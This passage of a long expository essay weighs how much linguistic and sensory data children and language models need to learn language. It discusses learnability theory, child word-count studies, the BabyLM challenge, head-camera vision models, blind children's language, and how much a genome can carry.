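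A learner that flips a switch whenever a sentence fails to parse, without checking whether the flip helped, never gets stuck, and in this small space it generally reaches the correct grammar sooner. The data requirements are modest. Berwick and Niyogi calculated an average of 35 sentences for the original learner when all patterns are equally common. Niyogi and Berwick (1996), in *A language learning model for finite parameter spaces*, estimated 100 to 150 sentences under more realistic assumptions about what the learner hears.

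None of this guarantees success with 40 switches. A learner that jumped to a random grammar after every sentence it could not parse would have about four chances in a million of landing on the right one, even if all 4,280,000 sentences in Johnson's estimate provoked a jump. Berwick and Niyogi themselves say that a need for exponentially many examples would count against such a model. So even if parameters make the amount of information small, finding the right grammar can still require a search that no child could complete.

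Later models are designed to shorten the search. In a scheme that Charles Yang proposed in 2002, and that *Stable variation in multidimensional competition* (2020) analyses, the learner keeps one probability for each switch, so it tracks 40 numbers instead of a trillion grammars. For each sentence it draws a complete grammar using those probabilities, then adjusts them depending on whether the sentence parses. But a failed parse does not show which switch was set wrongly. The naive version penalises every setting it drew, which takes little computation but can make correct settings less likely.

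*Merge on workspaces as Hopf algebra Markov chain* (December 2025) instead describes a model that reduces the data a learner needs. Positive examples turn parameters on, and a locality condition extends what the learner infers from small structures to structures of any size, so a child could learn about long sentences from short ones. This reduction depends on human grammars meeting the locality condition.

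### Learners with no grammar built in

In *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language* (2007), Chater and Vitányi asked whether a learner without innate grammar could learn a language. They described an ideal learner that looks for the shortest computer program able to reproduce everything it has heard, and predicts what that program would produce next. They assumed only that speech comes from a computable process mixed with chance. Given enough positive examples, this learner comes to predict the language accurately, judge which sentences are grammatical, and continue a conversation plausibly.

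It can do so because not hearing something becomes evidence. Suppose that one in eight laughs by speakers of L∞ has more than three syllables. The chance of hearing none of these in 100 laughs is then less than two in a million, so a learner who has heard none can safely prefer L3. This is consistent with Johnson's claim that noticing absences is no help against Gold's theorem. Gold allows a stream that withholds long laughs until the learner wrongly settles on L3, whereas the speakers in this model produce them at a fixed rate, whatever the learner has concluded.

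Chater and Vitányi show that enough positive examples contain the information needed to learn a language, but they do not say how many a child would need for a given construction. They also acknowledge that their learner makes calculations that no computer can perform, since no program can find the shortest program in every case. Their result therefore does not provide what an existence argument needs, which is a learner that runs on bounded resources.

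The computational linguists Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin argued in 2013 that the field had focused too much on the lack of corrections and too little on the computation needed to build a grammar from the data. They also accused their opponents of confusing the grammars a learner can represent with the languages it can learn. A child might be able to represent many grammars that she could never learn by listening. Their argument brings the linguists' debate close to the one about AI-by-Learning, because it makes the computation needed for search the main problem. It also applies to innate grammar, which reduces that computation only if it makes the right grammar easier to find.

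In 2007, Clark and Rémi Eyraud had published an example of a learner that needs little data and little computing. It assumes that two strings which can replace each other in one context can do so in every context. Languages for which this is true are called substitutable. Suppose the learner is given "The dog barked", "The dog that is in the corner barked" and "Is the dog hungry?" The first two sentences make "the dog" and "the dog that is in the corner" interchangeable. Swapping them in the third gives "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?", which was not in its input. No series of swaps produces the ungrammatical version. Clark and Eyraud proved that the learner can learn any substitutable language with a context-free grammar (a standard type that lets phrases nest inside phrases) from a sample of polynomial size, using a polynomial amount of computing.

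Clark and Eyraud's learner gets around Gold's theorem by giving up the ability to learn some languages, including L2. After hearing "ha" and "ha ha", it treats the two as interchangeable, so it replaces one "ha" in the longer laugh with two and soon accepts laughs of any length. This limitation matters because English isn't substitutable either. "Sleepy" and "sleeping" both fit "The child is ...", but "The child seems sleeping" is defective, as Berwick and colleagues observe in a different context. They reject this approach, along with several statistical ones, because they think it fails on the original examples and on a wider set. Clark and Eyraud's proof shows that general assumptions about patterns can make a class of structured languages efficiently learnable, but not that English belongs to such a class or that a child who learned this way would correctly interpret the sentence about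 eagles.

In 2022, Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi took nearly the opposite course, with a learner that can consider any computer program as its grammar and favours short programs that explain the strings it has seen. They gave it positive examples from 74 artificial languages, such as one whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It recovered the rule in almost all cases, often from few examples. This is mostly evidence about data, since it shows that a learner can consider a very wide class of hypotheses without needing an enormous sample. Because the search ran on real machines, it also provides evidence about computing that Chater and Vitányi's proof cannot. But the languages were tiny compared with English, and success at that size doesn't show how much more computing a larger language would need.

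Large language models have since produced grammatical text on a far greater scale. In *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) accept that this contradicts the claim that nothing could learn anything like a language without a built-in capacity specific to language. But they argue that it is weak evidence about children, who learn by different mechanisms, from far less language, and with help from gesture, tone of voice and their surroundings. Other researchers have removed the difference in quantity by training models on about as many words as a child encounters.

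## How many words children hear, and what can be learned from that many

To train a model on as many words as a child hears, researchers first need to estimate that number. In the best-known attempt, Hart and Risley (1995) recorded 42 families in Kansas for an hour a month and counted the words. Between the ages of one and three, children of parents on welfare heard about 620 words an hour, children of working-class parents 1,250, and children of professionals 2,150. At 14 waking hours a day, the difference between the first and last groups comes to about 31 million words by the age of four, which is roughly where the phrase "30 million word gap" comes from.

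*How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* (Brushe, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) points out that only six of the families were on welfare and that filming usually took place in the early evening. Later work found that families talk more than usual at that time, so multiplying the recorded rate by all waking hours overestimates how many words children hear.

Newer studies use a recorder that the child wears in a vest all day. Software called LENA estimates how many words adults spoke within about ten feet, leaving out stretches where people talk over each other. In a test on 70 hours of recordings, the software agreed with human transcribers about adult words 82 per cent of the time. Gilkerson and colleagues used LENA with 329 families in Denver and estimated that the gap between the most and least educated families was 4 million words at age four.

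The Australian babies in Brushe and colleagues' study heard an average of 16,846 adult words a day at six months and 14,889 at twelve months. The six-month recordings ranged from 2,958 to 39,583 words. Each family recorded a single day of its own choosing, so part of this thirteenfold range probably reflects differences between days. The mother's education made no real difference at six or twelve months. *The education word gap emerges by 18 months* (Brushe, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) found an education gap of 3,851 words a day by that age, though families with the same education still differed widely.

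### Directed speech, overheard speech and a running total

LENA counts speech that a child overhears, such as a father's phone call, as well as speech addressed to the child, such as a bedtime story. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, take from Gilkerson's work an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. They note that the amount of speech addressed to children varies by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups. Among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia, Cristia and colleagues (2019) found that people direct very little speech to children.

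*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares that finding with studies of children learning English, for whom directed speech matters a good deal and overheard speech has a limited effect. The two findings are hard to reconcile, since Tsimane children do learn their language. Either they learn more from overheard speech than English-speaking children do, or a small amount of directed speech is enough. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* (Räsänen and Kocharov, 2025) cites an estimate by Coffey and colleagues that ranges from a few hours of speech a year to several thousand, depending on what is counted.

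The table below projects these yearly rates forward. The first row is based on the assumption that a child in the low case learns only from speech directed at her, and that such speech makes up a tenth of what she hears.

| Case | Words a year | By age 2 | By age 5 | By age 10 | By age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed speech only | 0.2 million | 0.4 million | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
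| Low | 2 million | 4 million | 10 million | 20 million | 40 million |
| Australian average at 12 months | 5.4 million | 11 million | 27 million | 54 million | 109 million |
| High | 7 million | 14 million | 35 million | 70 million | 140 million |

The later columns are the least certain, because the recordings come from children under four and older children also read. A person who reads for an hour a day at 200 words a minute takes in another 4.4 million words a year. If she starts at ten, the high case at age 20 rises to about 184 million words.

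The five-year column agrees fairly well with the estimate of 4,280,000 sentences that Johnson cites. Sentences addressed to small children are short, and at three or four words each, these would come to about 15 million words. Bazin and colleagues give a higher figure, about 50 million words by age five. A child would have to hear about 27,000 words a day to reach that total, which is well above the Australian average but within the range for individual days.

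### Five or six orders of magnitude

In 2023 the psychologist Michael Frank compared the billions or trillions of words used to train language models with the millions that children hear. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* still starts from this comparison. Warstadt and colleagues estimated that models receive a thousand to ten thousand times as many words as children. The gap has since grown, and Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2026) report in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* that training sets now contain up to tens of trillions of words.

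Leaving aside the table's first row, ten trillion words is between 300,000 and a million times what a five-year-old has heard. A child in the high case would need 1.4 million years to hear that many. Developers usually count tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text, rather than words. A word can be several tokens, but this changes the ratio far less than the uncertainty about how many words children hear does.

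The ratio overstates how much text a machine needs to learn a language, since the model also learns chemistry, law and programming from the same trillions of words. BERT, an earlier language model, trained on just over 3 billion words. Researchers can find out how much grammar a model can learn from less text by training one on a smaller dataset.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition, first held in 2023, to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text. One track allows 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in her first two to five years. Another allows 100 million, which the organisers got by rounding up the high estimate of what a child hears by age 12. The organisers also supply a corpus. In the first year, over half of it was transcribed or scripted speech, but film subtitles made up 31 per cent of the corpus and speech to children only 5 per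 cent. The share of speech to children later rose to 29 per cent, and entrants may now use their own text instead.

The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and the majority vote of a group scores 96 per cent.

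| Round | Entry | Words allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80% on BLiMP |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% on BLiMP |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% on BLiMP |
| 2025 | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 10 million | 58.3 on average across language tasks |
| 2025 | Simple Diffusion | 100 million | 58.4 on average across language tasks |
| 2026 | Qwenfant | 100 million in three languages | 52.4 on average across multilingual tasks |

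The averages for 2025 and 2026 cover different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other or with the BLiMP scores. Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, retrained the previous year's winning design as a baseline. It scored 57.3 when trained on 10 million words, slightly below the new winner, but 63.0 when trained on 100 million, well above the winner.

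The 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together. Edman and Fraser's entry, described in *Qwenfant* (2026), ranked first when they submitted it, 6.5 points above the organisers' baseline. They had an existing language model shorten the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. That model had learned from far more text than the rules allow an entrant, so its rewriting may have given their system some of that extra knowledge. The effect seems to have been modest, since the rewriting accounted for fewer than three of the roughly 11 points their system gained over the baseline on the public tasks. Joining short fragments into longer passages accounted for about six.

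*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports two scores on tests of grammar alone. The best English BLiMP score on the 2026 leaderboard in early May was 80.75 per cent, from the English-only track for 100 million words. A model trained only on French scored 85.97 per cent on a Quebec French counterpart of the test. A child-sized corpus can therefore teach a good deal of grammar in languages other than English too.

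### What the small models fail to learn

Many of the remaining failures are in the constructions that linguists argue about. Bazin and colleagues report that a standard model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test of those constructions. Such models did hardly better than chance at forming questions such as "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?", and increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words did not help. Other researchers trained models only on recorded family conversations, and those models also failed to adopt the main-clause rule that children learn.

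Wilcox and other organisers of the competition (2025) conclude that models can learn robust generalisations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for a human mind. Bazin and colleagues, who are critics of the competition, reply that nobody can call Chomsky's argument refuted while the models fail on his own examples, but that these failures don't show that an innate grammar is necessary either. Both positions fit the scores. General-purpose learners get most of BLiMP right after training on about as many words as a child hears, which is hard to explain if grammar as a whole is unlearnable from so little. On questions, children have some advantage that the models lack, which could be a prior or information that a transcript leaves out.

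One result suggests that the models and children learn in different ways. Models trained on 4.3 million words of family conversation scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues argue that realistic input should make some difference if the models learn as infants do.

Grammar is also only a small part of the cognition that the existence argument is about. Charpentier and colleagues could not get models of this size to learn a task reliably from a few examples in a prompt. They cite work in which the internal mechanism for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. They also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at detecting when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

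### Verbs learned from speech to children

Zhu and colleagues used small models to study what children could learn about verbs from the speech they hear. Many verbs are hard to learn by watching. A parent who says "Let's see if Granny's home!" may be reaching for the phone and not looking at anything. But the clause "if Granny's home" is a clue that "see" can be about what somebody knows. Syntactic bootstrapping is the hypothesis that children use such clues.

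The models were trained on about 3 million sentences of child-directed speech, or 10 million tokens. Some were trained on the intact sentences, and others on versions with the word order shuffled, which removes the syntax, or with the words around each verb replaced by others of the same grammatical type, which removes information about which words usually appear with the verb. Shuffling impaired verb learning more than replacing the surrounding words did, and it affected mental verbs more than physical ones. Information about which words usually appear together mattered more for learning nouns than for learning verbs.

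Ten million tokens of speech to children contain syntactic clues to the meanings of verbs, and a learner with no built-in grammar can pick them up. The models can't show whether children use these clues, but Zhu and colleagues cite several experiments in which two-year-olds did. The models also had an easier task, because they received written words, while an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound.

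### Repeated passes and children's own speech

A model that trains on 100 million words usually goes through them several times. The 2025 winner in the larger track made ten passes, for a billion words of exposure in all, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Bazin and colleagues regard this as a serious and neglected flaw in the comparison. The BabyLM organisers at first set no limit, reasoning that people remember what they hear and can go on learning from the memory. Since 2025 they have capped exposure, usually at ten passes. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that they consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child.

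The objection is sound if the models are supposed to show how children learn. It is weaker against the claim that the data suffice, because repeated passes over the same text add computation but no new sentences.

In *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models*, Zhao, Duan and Cai (2025) argue that the word counts leave out language that children produce for themselves. A toddler who sees a toy train may think "train" without anyone saying it. Children also talk to themselves, first aloud and later silently, and during sleep their brains replay what they heard that day. Without measuring either effect, the paper suggests that self-directed speech effectively doubles a child's exposure, and that adding replay might bring 100 million words to 300 million.

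In the Australian recordings, 18-month-olds made about one speech-like sound for every seven words they heard from adults. Even if every sound were a word, counting the children's own sounds would raise the total by only about 14 per cent. A talkative four-year-old produces much more, and no recorder can pick up inner speech, so the total could double at later ages.

Even a threefold increase would barely narrow the gap with language models. It would bring a 20-year-old in the high case to 420 million words, about one 24,000th of ten trillion. She would have had to talk to herself at nearly 16,000 words a second, day and night, since birth to make up the difference.

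Self-produced speech also differs from the speech of others as input. A child who mutters "runned" gets no new evidence about English from hearing herself, although she may get some if an adult overhears and answers. In the terms of learning theory, self-talk and replay are further computation on examples the child already has, much like a model's extra passes over its training data, and add no new examples. If Zhao and colleagues are right about how much of this children do, children's learning is more like training with repeated passes than Bazin and colleagues suggest.

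### How much computing the learning takes

The word counts set a fairly firm upper limit on the language data a child needs. By age five, a learner with a human brain and upbringing can master a language from a few tens of millions of words, and possibly from far fewer if overheard speech contributes little. The counts are almost no evidence of how much computation this learning takes, since learning noisy parity also needs few examples but a prohibitive amount of search.

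BabyLM's rules limit words and passes over the training data but not FLOPs (floating-point operations, the sums and multiplications a computer carries out), as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes. Choshen and colleagues chose not to limit computation, partly because some estimates suggest that entries are unlikely to use more of it than a child's brain does. In 2024, entries that used more computation tended to score higher. In 2025, when the rules capped repetition, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and score in the two text-only tracks.

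We know how much computation it takes to train the models, which we don't know for a child's brain. The 2025 baseline for 100 million words had about 120 million adjustable numbers and processed 1.6 billion tokens over its ten passes. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per adjustable number per token, training took about 10^18 FLOPs, which one modern graphics processor can do in a few hours. So the part of English grammar that such a model learns takes little compute to learn with that design. This estimate does not cover learning to form questions, which the small models have yet to do. It also excludes the years of trial and error that researchers spent finding the design.

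## How much sensory experience children get

Word counts leave out nearly everything that reaches a child's senses. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that children get plenty of data once vision is included. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in which he estimated that all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes and would take a person 400,000 years to read. He said a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes alone.

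His estimate assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries roughly one byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes.

The arithmetic is right, but the byte per fibre is uncertain. In 2024 LeCun gave a total ten times as large. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he puts the optic nerve's capacity at 20 megabytes a second and the child's total at 10^15 bytes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out the same calculation with ten bytes per fibre, and concludes that the child has seen 50 times as much data as the biggest language models. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, checked the rate and found a figure nearer 2 megabytes a second, which matches his later estimate.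 (The post also assumed 16 waking hours a day, which few toddlers manage.)

At the Australian average, a four-year-old has heard about 22 million words, or about 110 million bytes at five bytes per word. LeCun's later total for visual input is a million times that. Language models are also trained on up to a million times as many words as children hear, so vision seems to make up the whole shortfall.

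### Bytes received and bits used

The total depends heavily on where between eye and action one measures it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the cone cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 gigabits a second. The retina compresses this signal, and they put the capacity of each optic nerve at 100 megabits a second or less. *The restless brain* gives much lower figures, with a million bits a second leaving the retina and 10,000 reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. Zheng and Meister put human behaviour at about ten bits a second. The table below applies each rate to 16,000 waking hours.

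| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Bytes by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Cone cells, both eyes | 3.2 billion | 2 × 10^16 |
| Optic nerves at full capacity | 200 million | 1 × 10^15 |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's later estimate | 16 million | 1 × 10^14 |
| Output of the retina, lower estimate | 1 million | 7 × 10^12 |
| Arrival in the visual cortex | 10,000 | 7 × 10^10 |
| Behaviour | 10 | 7 × 10^7 |

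Zheng and Meister get the last rate from tasks with a clear right answer. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second, and English carries only about one bit per character because it is so predictable. A champion who studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded took in about 65 bits, or 12 a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this kind of rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. It leaves out how hard the typist hits the keys and anything the typist sees that doesn't affect the typing.

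The rate of ten bits a second does not refute LeCun's 10^14 bytes, because the first measures behavioural output and the second measures sensory input. In the noisy parity problem, a learner that sees 300 strings of 100 bits, each with its label, receives about 30,000 bits. The hidden subset takes 100 bits to write down, and each answer the learner later gives is a single bit. LeCun's total corresponds to the 30,000 bits, and the behavioural rate corresponds to the one-bit answers. An observer could not tell from either figure that the learner needed a few hundred examples.

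Zheng and Meister conclude that a person who took in ten bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They answer the objection that the brain absorbs far more without our noticing by citing an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. If the kittens learned that edges fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, they learned log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But this figure covers only the adjustment of a brain that already detects edges, and a learner without edge detectors would have much more to learn. The example also concerns simple statistics of a scene, whereas a child has to learn what spoons and faces look like. Zheng and Meister allow that sensory input might shape the brain in some way that bypasses perception, but know of no convincing proposal for how.

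A more direct objection to LeCun's total is that each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before. He accepts that video is redundant. Le's notes add that self-supervised learning, in which a system predicts one part of its input from another without labels, needs redundancy. This partly answers the objection, since television static has no redundancy and nobody can learn anything from it. But a learner that receives the same parity example a thousand times still has only one equation, and a child who stares at the kitchen wall similarly gets little new information.

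Repeated views of the same object can differ, as when a mug turns in the hand. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) proposes that such views help infants generalise from few examples. It uses mealtime images from a collection of recordings made with head cameras worn by 100 infants. If that is right, some of the repetition is useful, but we can't tell how much from a byte count.

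### Machines trained on what children see

Researchers can test this by training a model on recordings from a child's point of view. SAYCam contains about 500 hours of video from three children, S, A and Y, who wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The SAYCam researchers encouraged parents to record one hour at a fixed time and the other at a random time, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025). Child S recorded the most, but his 221 hours cover less than 3 per cent of the time he was awake in those two years.

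*The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger collection than SAYCam, with sharper video. Its first release had 868 hours from 31 families, and the camera's tall field of view captures both an adult's face and whatever is in the child's hands. The BabyView project's *Dataset* page lists 1,428 hours for the second release and a target of 4,000, about one year of a child's waking life. Neither collection is a random sample of childhood, because the SAYCam children all had a psychologist as their main caregiver, and BabyView parents choose when to record and leave out bath time.

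Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained vision models on about 200 hours of video from child S, with no labels and no built-in knowledge of objects. Across a range of tests, the best models averaged about 70 per cent of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet. They learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects. Models trained to fill in missing parts of a picture could guess the outline or colour of a half-hidden object but struggled with its details. Training on video from the other two children gave similar results.

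Long and colleagues then tried more video. They trained the same kind of model on several datasets, froze each model, and fitted a simple classifier to its output to measure how accurately the classifier identified the objects in ImageNet photographs.

| Training data | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| SAYCam | 53% |
| SAYCam and 430 hours of BabyView | 53% |
| SAYCam and 868 hours of BabyView | 53% |
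| 3,670 hours of video from adults' head cameras | 54% |
| ImageNet's own photographs | 78% |

Doubling the BabyView footage made no difference to this score. Long and colleagues extended the trend from smaller samples and estimated that the model would need more than 10 million hours of such video to match people. At 4,000 waking hours a year, that is 2,500 years. The exact figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated from about a thousand hours to ten million. Long and colleagues also point out that toddlers can't name everything in ImageNet either. But a four-year-old has been awake for only 16,000 hours, so the model would have to improve far more per hour of video than it has so far for a child's visual experience to be enough.

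### Matching words to pictures

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could learn the meanings of words from one child's recordings. They took 61 hours of video from child S, less than 1 per cent of his waking time over the period, and paired what people said with frames from the same moments. One neural network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words. Training made the two lists more similar when the frame and words came from the same moment and less similar when they didn't. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and the sight of a ball end up with similar lists.

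In the test, the model had to choose which of four pictures matched a word. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time across 22 common categories, where guessing would score 25 per cent. A learner that knew half the words and guessed the rest would do about as well. CLIP, a model trained on an enormous number of captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7 per cent on the same test, so some of the pictures were hard to identify.

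*On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* repeated the experiment with all three children, using software to transcribe the speech. On 41 categories, the models scored 51 per cent for S, 49 for Y and 43 for A. In many of A's recordings, her parents were discussing something that was not in view. Even for S, the words closely matched the picture in fewer than 8 per cent of the training pairs. Giving the model for S about three and a half times as much data improved its score on the original test from 57 to 63 per cent.

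The models did much worse with photographs of objects on a plain white background. Those trained on S's recordings scored 36 to 37 per cent, those trained on A's scored 30, and those trained on Y's scored 28. A learner that knew one word in 25 and guessed the others would score 28 per cent. Toddlers, by contrast, can point to a ball in a picture book they have never opened. The models were also trained on transcripts instead of speech, and could go through the same recordings up to a hundred times.

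The study concludes that a child's surroundings contain enough information to learn many word meanings without biases specific to language. The results support this for common nouns, since a fairly generic learner picked up some of them from about 1% of a child's experience. But the vision results give no reason to expect that a hundred times as much video would close the gap for these models.

LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that learning from video by prediction, which he had worked on for at least ten years, turned out to be much harder than learning from text. A system can give a probability to every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next video frame. He wants systems to predict an abstract summary of the scene instead, leaving out details such as the texture of a carpet. This explanation is in tension with the byte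 count, because if he is right, machines lack a good way to learn from video, and more footage will not provide one. Children might owe their advantage to better built-in assumptions or to a better method of learning. They also choose what to look at, which a model trained on somebody else's recording can't do.

### Children who are born blind

If vision supplied the data missing from the word counts, children born blind should have enormous trouble learning to talk. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any table comparing human sensory data with a model's training data should include blind and deafblind people, and should also count the images that current models train on.

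Blind children learn words more slowly at first. In *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (2024), Erin Campbell, Robin Casillas and Elika Bergelson used parents' reports on 40 children who were blind from birth and aged between 7 months and nearly five years. On average, the children were about half a year behind sighted children in the number of words they said, though they varied a great deal. The delay was larger among the older children, so the study does not show when blind children catch up. The blind children's vocabularies had similar proportions of nouns, verbs and words for things that people mainly see to those of sighted children.

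In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed a few blind children closely and found that by about age three their speech was close to that of sighted children. One girl, Kelli, took "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When told to look up, blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads, but Kelli raised her hands. She tapped an object when she was allowed to touch it but not look at it, and ran her hands all over it when she was allowed to look. She also understood that colour words name a property of physical objects, and that she had to ask sighted people what colour something was. Landau and Gleitman argued that the sentences around a verb helped her separate "look" and "see" from other verbs. Zhu and colleagues' small models learned from similar clues in speech to children.

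Blind adults also know a lot about colour. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Blind people miss some arbitrary facts about colour but still learn how colour works, and they must learn much of this from what others say.

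These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that vision makes up for trillions of missing words. An extra half-year of hearing speech at the Australian average adds fewer than 3 million words. Even if some blind children need several extra years to catch up, they would hear tens of millions of words at most in that time. They learn the language without the 10^14 bytes from the optic nerves.

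LeCun could reply that blind children have other senses. In the 2024 interview he said that touch has about the same bandwidth as vision and hearing a little less, so by his count a blind child loses between a third and a half of the data. The evidence from blindness therefore counts against the importance of vision, not of sensory experience in general. Nobody can observe a child who learns with no senses. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and went on to earn a university degree, but she had already seen and heard by then, had an exceptional teacher, and could still feel.

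LeCun is also concerned mainly with knowledge of the physical world rather than grammar, such as the fact that unsupported objects fall. Sight may well be the quickest way to learn such facts, but even here it is one of several sources of evidence. A blind child can learn that objects fall by dropping a cup and hearing it land.

A large sensory total does little to weaken the existence argument. A hundred terabytes fits on a handful of hard drives, so engineers could supply a machine with as much data as a child receives. The total does make children seem less like they learn from almost nothing. But blind children learn with much less sensory data, and machines given samples of the same video learn far less than children do, which makes it more likely that much of the difference lies in the brain.

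## What a child is born with and how much the genome can carry

If children owe much of their advantage over machines to their brains, they may be born with much of what they would otherwise have to learn. This is the strongest reply to the existence argument, and its force depends on how much such a head start helps and how much of it the genome can carry.

### What a prior saves

Learning theory can put a number on the value of a prior. Suppose that a learner receives random labelled examples and chooses any hypothesis that fits them all. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes from Princeton, prove that the chosen hypothesis will very probably be accurate if the number of examples, m, satisfies

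m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class H, and ln is the natural logarithm. ε is the highest error rate the learner accepts on new cases, and δ is the accepted probability that the error rate will be higher. The class must be finite and contain a hypothesis that fits, and the examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new cases.

The proof is short. With ε = 0.1, a hypothesis that is wrong more than a tenth of the time has at most a 90 per cent chance of fitting one random example, and at most a 0.9^m chance of fitting m of them. There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × 0.9^m. The formula gives an m large enough to make this at most δ.

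The table compares two classes of hypotheses. Singling out one hypothesis takes a million bits in the first class and a thousand bits in the second. The accepted error rate is 10% and the accepted risk is 1%.

| Bits to single out a hypothesis | Number of hypotheses | Natural logarithm of that number | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 693,147 | 6.9 million |
| 1,000 | 2^1,000 | 693 | 7,000 |

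A prior that excludes everything outside the smaller class therefore cuts the number of examples required a thousandfold, as long as that class contains the right hypothesis. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be more than the learner needs. For error-free parity over 100 bits, it gives about 740, although slightly more than 100 are enough.

This saving is only in the number of examples. The proof assumes that the learner always finds a hypothesis that fits, however long that takes. The smaller class still has about 10^301 members, too many for any computer to try. A smaller class can also be harder to search than a larger one. In Hirahara's cases, elimination quickly finds some rule that fits the data, and the problem becomes NP-hard only when the rule must also have a short program.

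Having fewer examples can also make learning slower. Daniely and Linial (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, studied a learner that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, where at most three of the n inputs are nonzero. About n/ε² examples contain enough information to learn a good rule. But if a certain problem related to SAT is hard, no fast method can learn one from so few examples, whereas a fast method exists for about n²/ε². With a thousand inputs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these amounts are 100,000 and 100 million examples. Memory can also limit learning. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) describes a theorem implying that a parity learner needs either memory that grows with the square of n or exponentially many examples.

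A child who learns from little data may therefore be doing a lot of computing, perhaps more than she would need with more data. A prior can also reduce the computing if it makes the search easier and not just the class smaller. *Neural rhythms as priors of speech computations* gives the example of a network that avoids the hardest part of the search by starting in a favourable configuration.

### The size of the genome

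The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that animals get their head start mostly from their genes, and that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning algorithms. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

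He explains this by natural selection. If one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth and a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month. Learning is useful when the world varies too much for a fixed response to work. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

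Zador concedes that humans are an outlier, because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Colts and spiders show that a genome can carry complicated skills, but they are much weaker evidence that the human genome carries the skills that adults have and newborns lack, such as holding a conversation or planning a journey.

The human genome also has limited room. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each with four possible values. Each pair therefore holds two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Much of the genome has no known function. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of it, or about 78 megabytes, which must include the information for building organs such as the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

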